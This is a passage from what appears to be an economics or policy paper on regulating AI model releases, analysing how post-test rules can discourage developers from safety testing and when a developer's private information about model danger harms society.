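The reward for ignorance is also fairly robust. A rule that applies only after a bad test result discourages testing whenever the developer would profit on average from the models the rule stops. In the original example, those models have an average danger of 0.65, so the rule discourages testing if the developer bears less than about 31% of the harm. If no model's danger exceeds 0.50, that limit rises to 50%. Treating untested models as dangerous removes the reward in both cases, but it can be too strict when most models are safe. In the second case, releasing an untested model is worth 5 to society on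 average, and applying the social cutoff after a perfect test is worth 9. If the test costs more than 4, society does better to skip it and allow the release. A regulator could therefore exempt small models that are clearly weaker than ones already on the market.

The result that a developer's private information can harm society is the least general of the three. With a profit of 20 and danger levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, it holds only if the social benefit is below 25 and the developer's own cutoff falls in a narrow range, which is 0.40 to 0.50 when the benefit is 20. In the table above, society never does worse with an informed developer than with an uninformed one, and it does much better under discretion.
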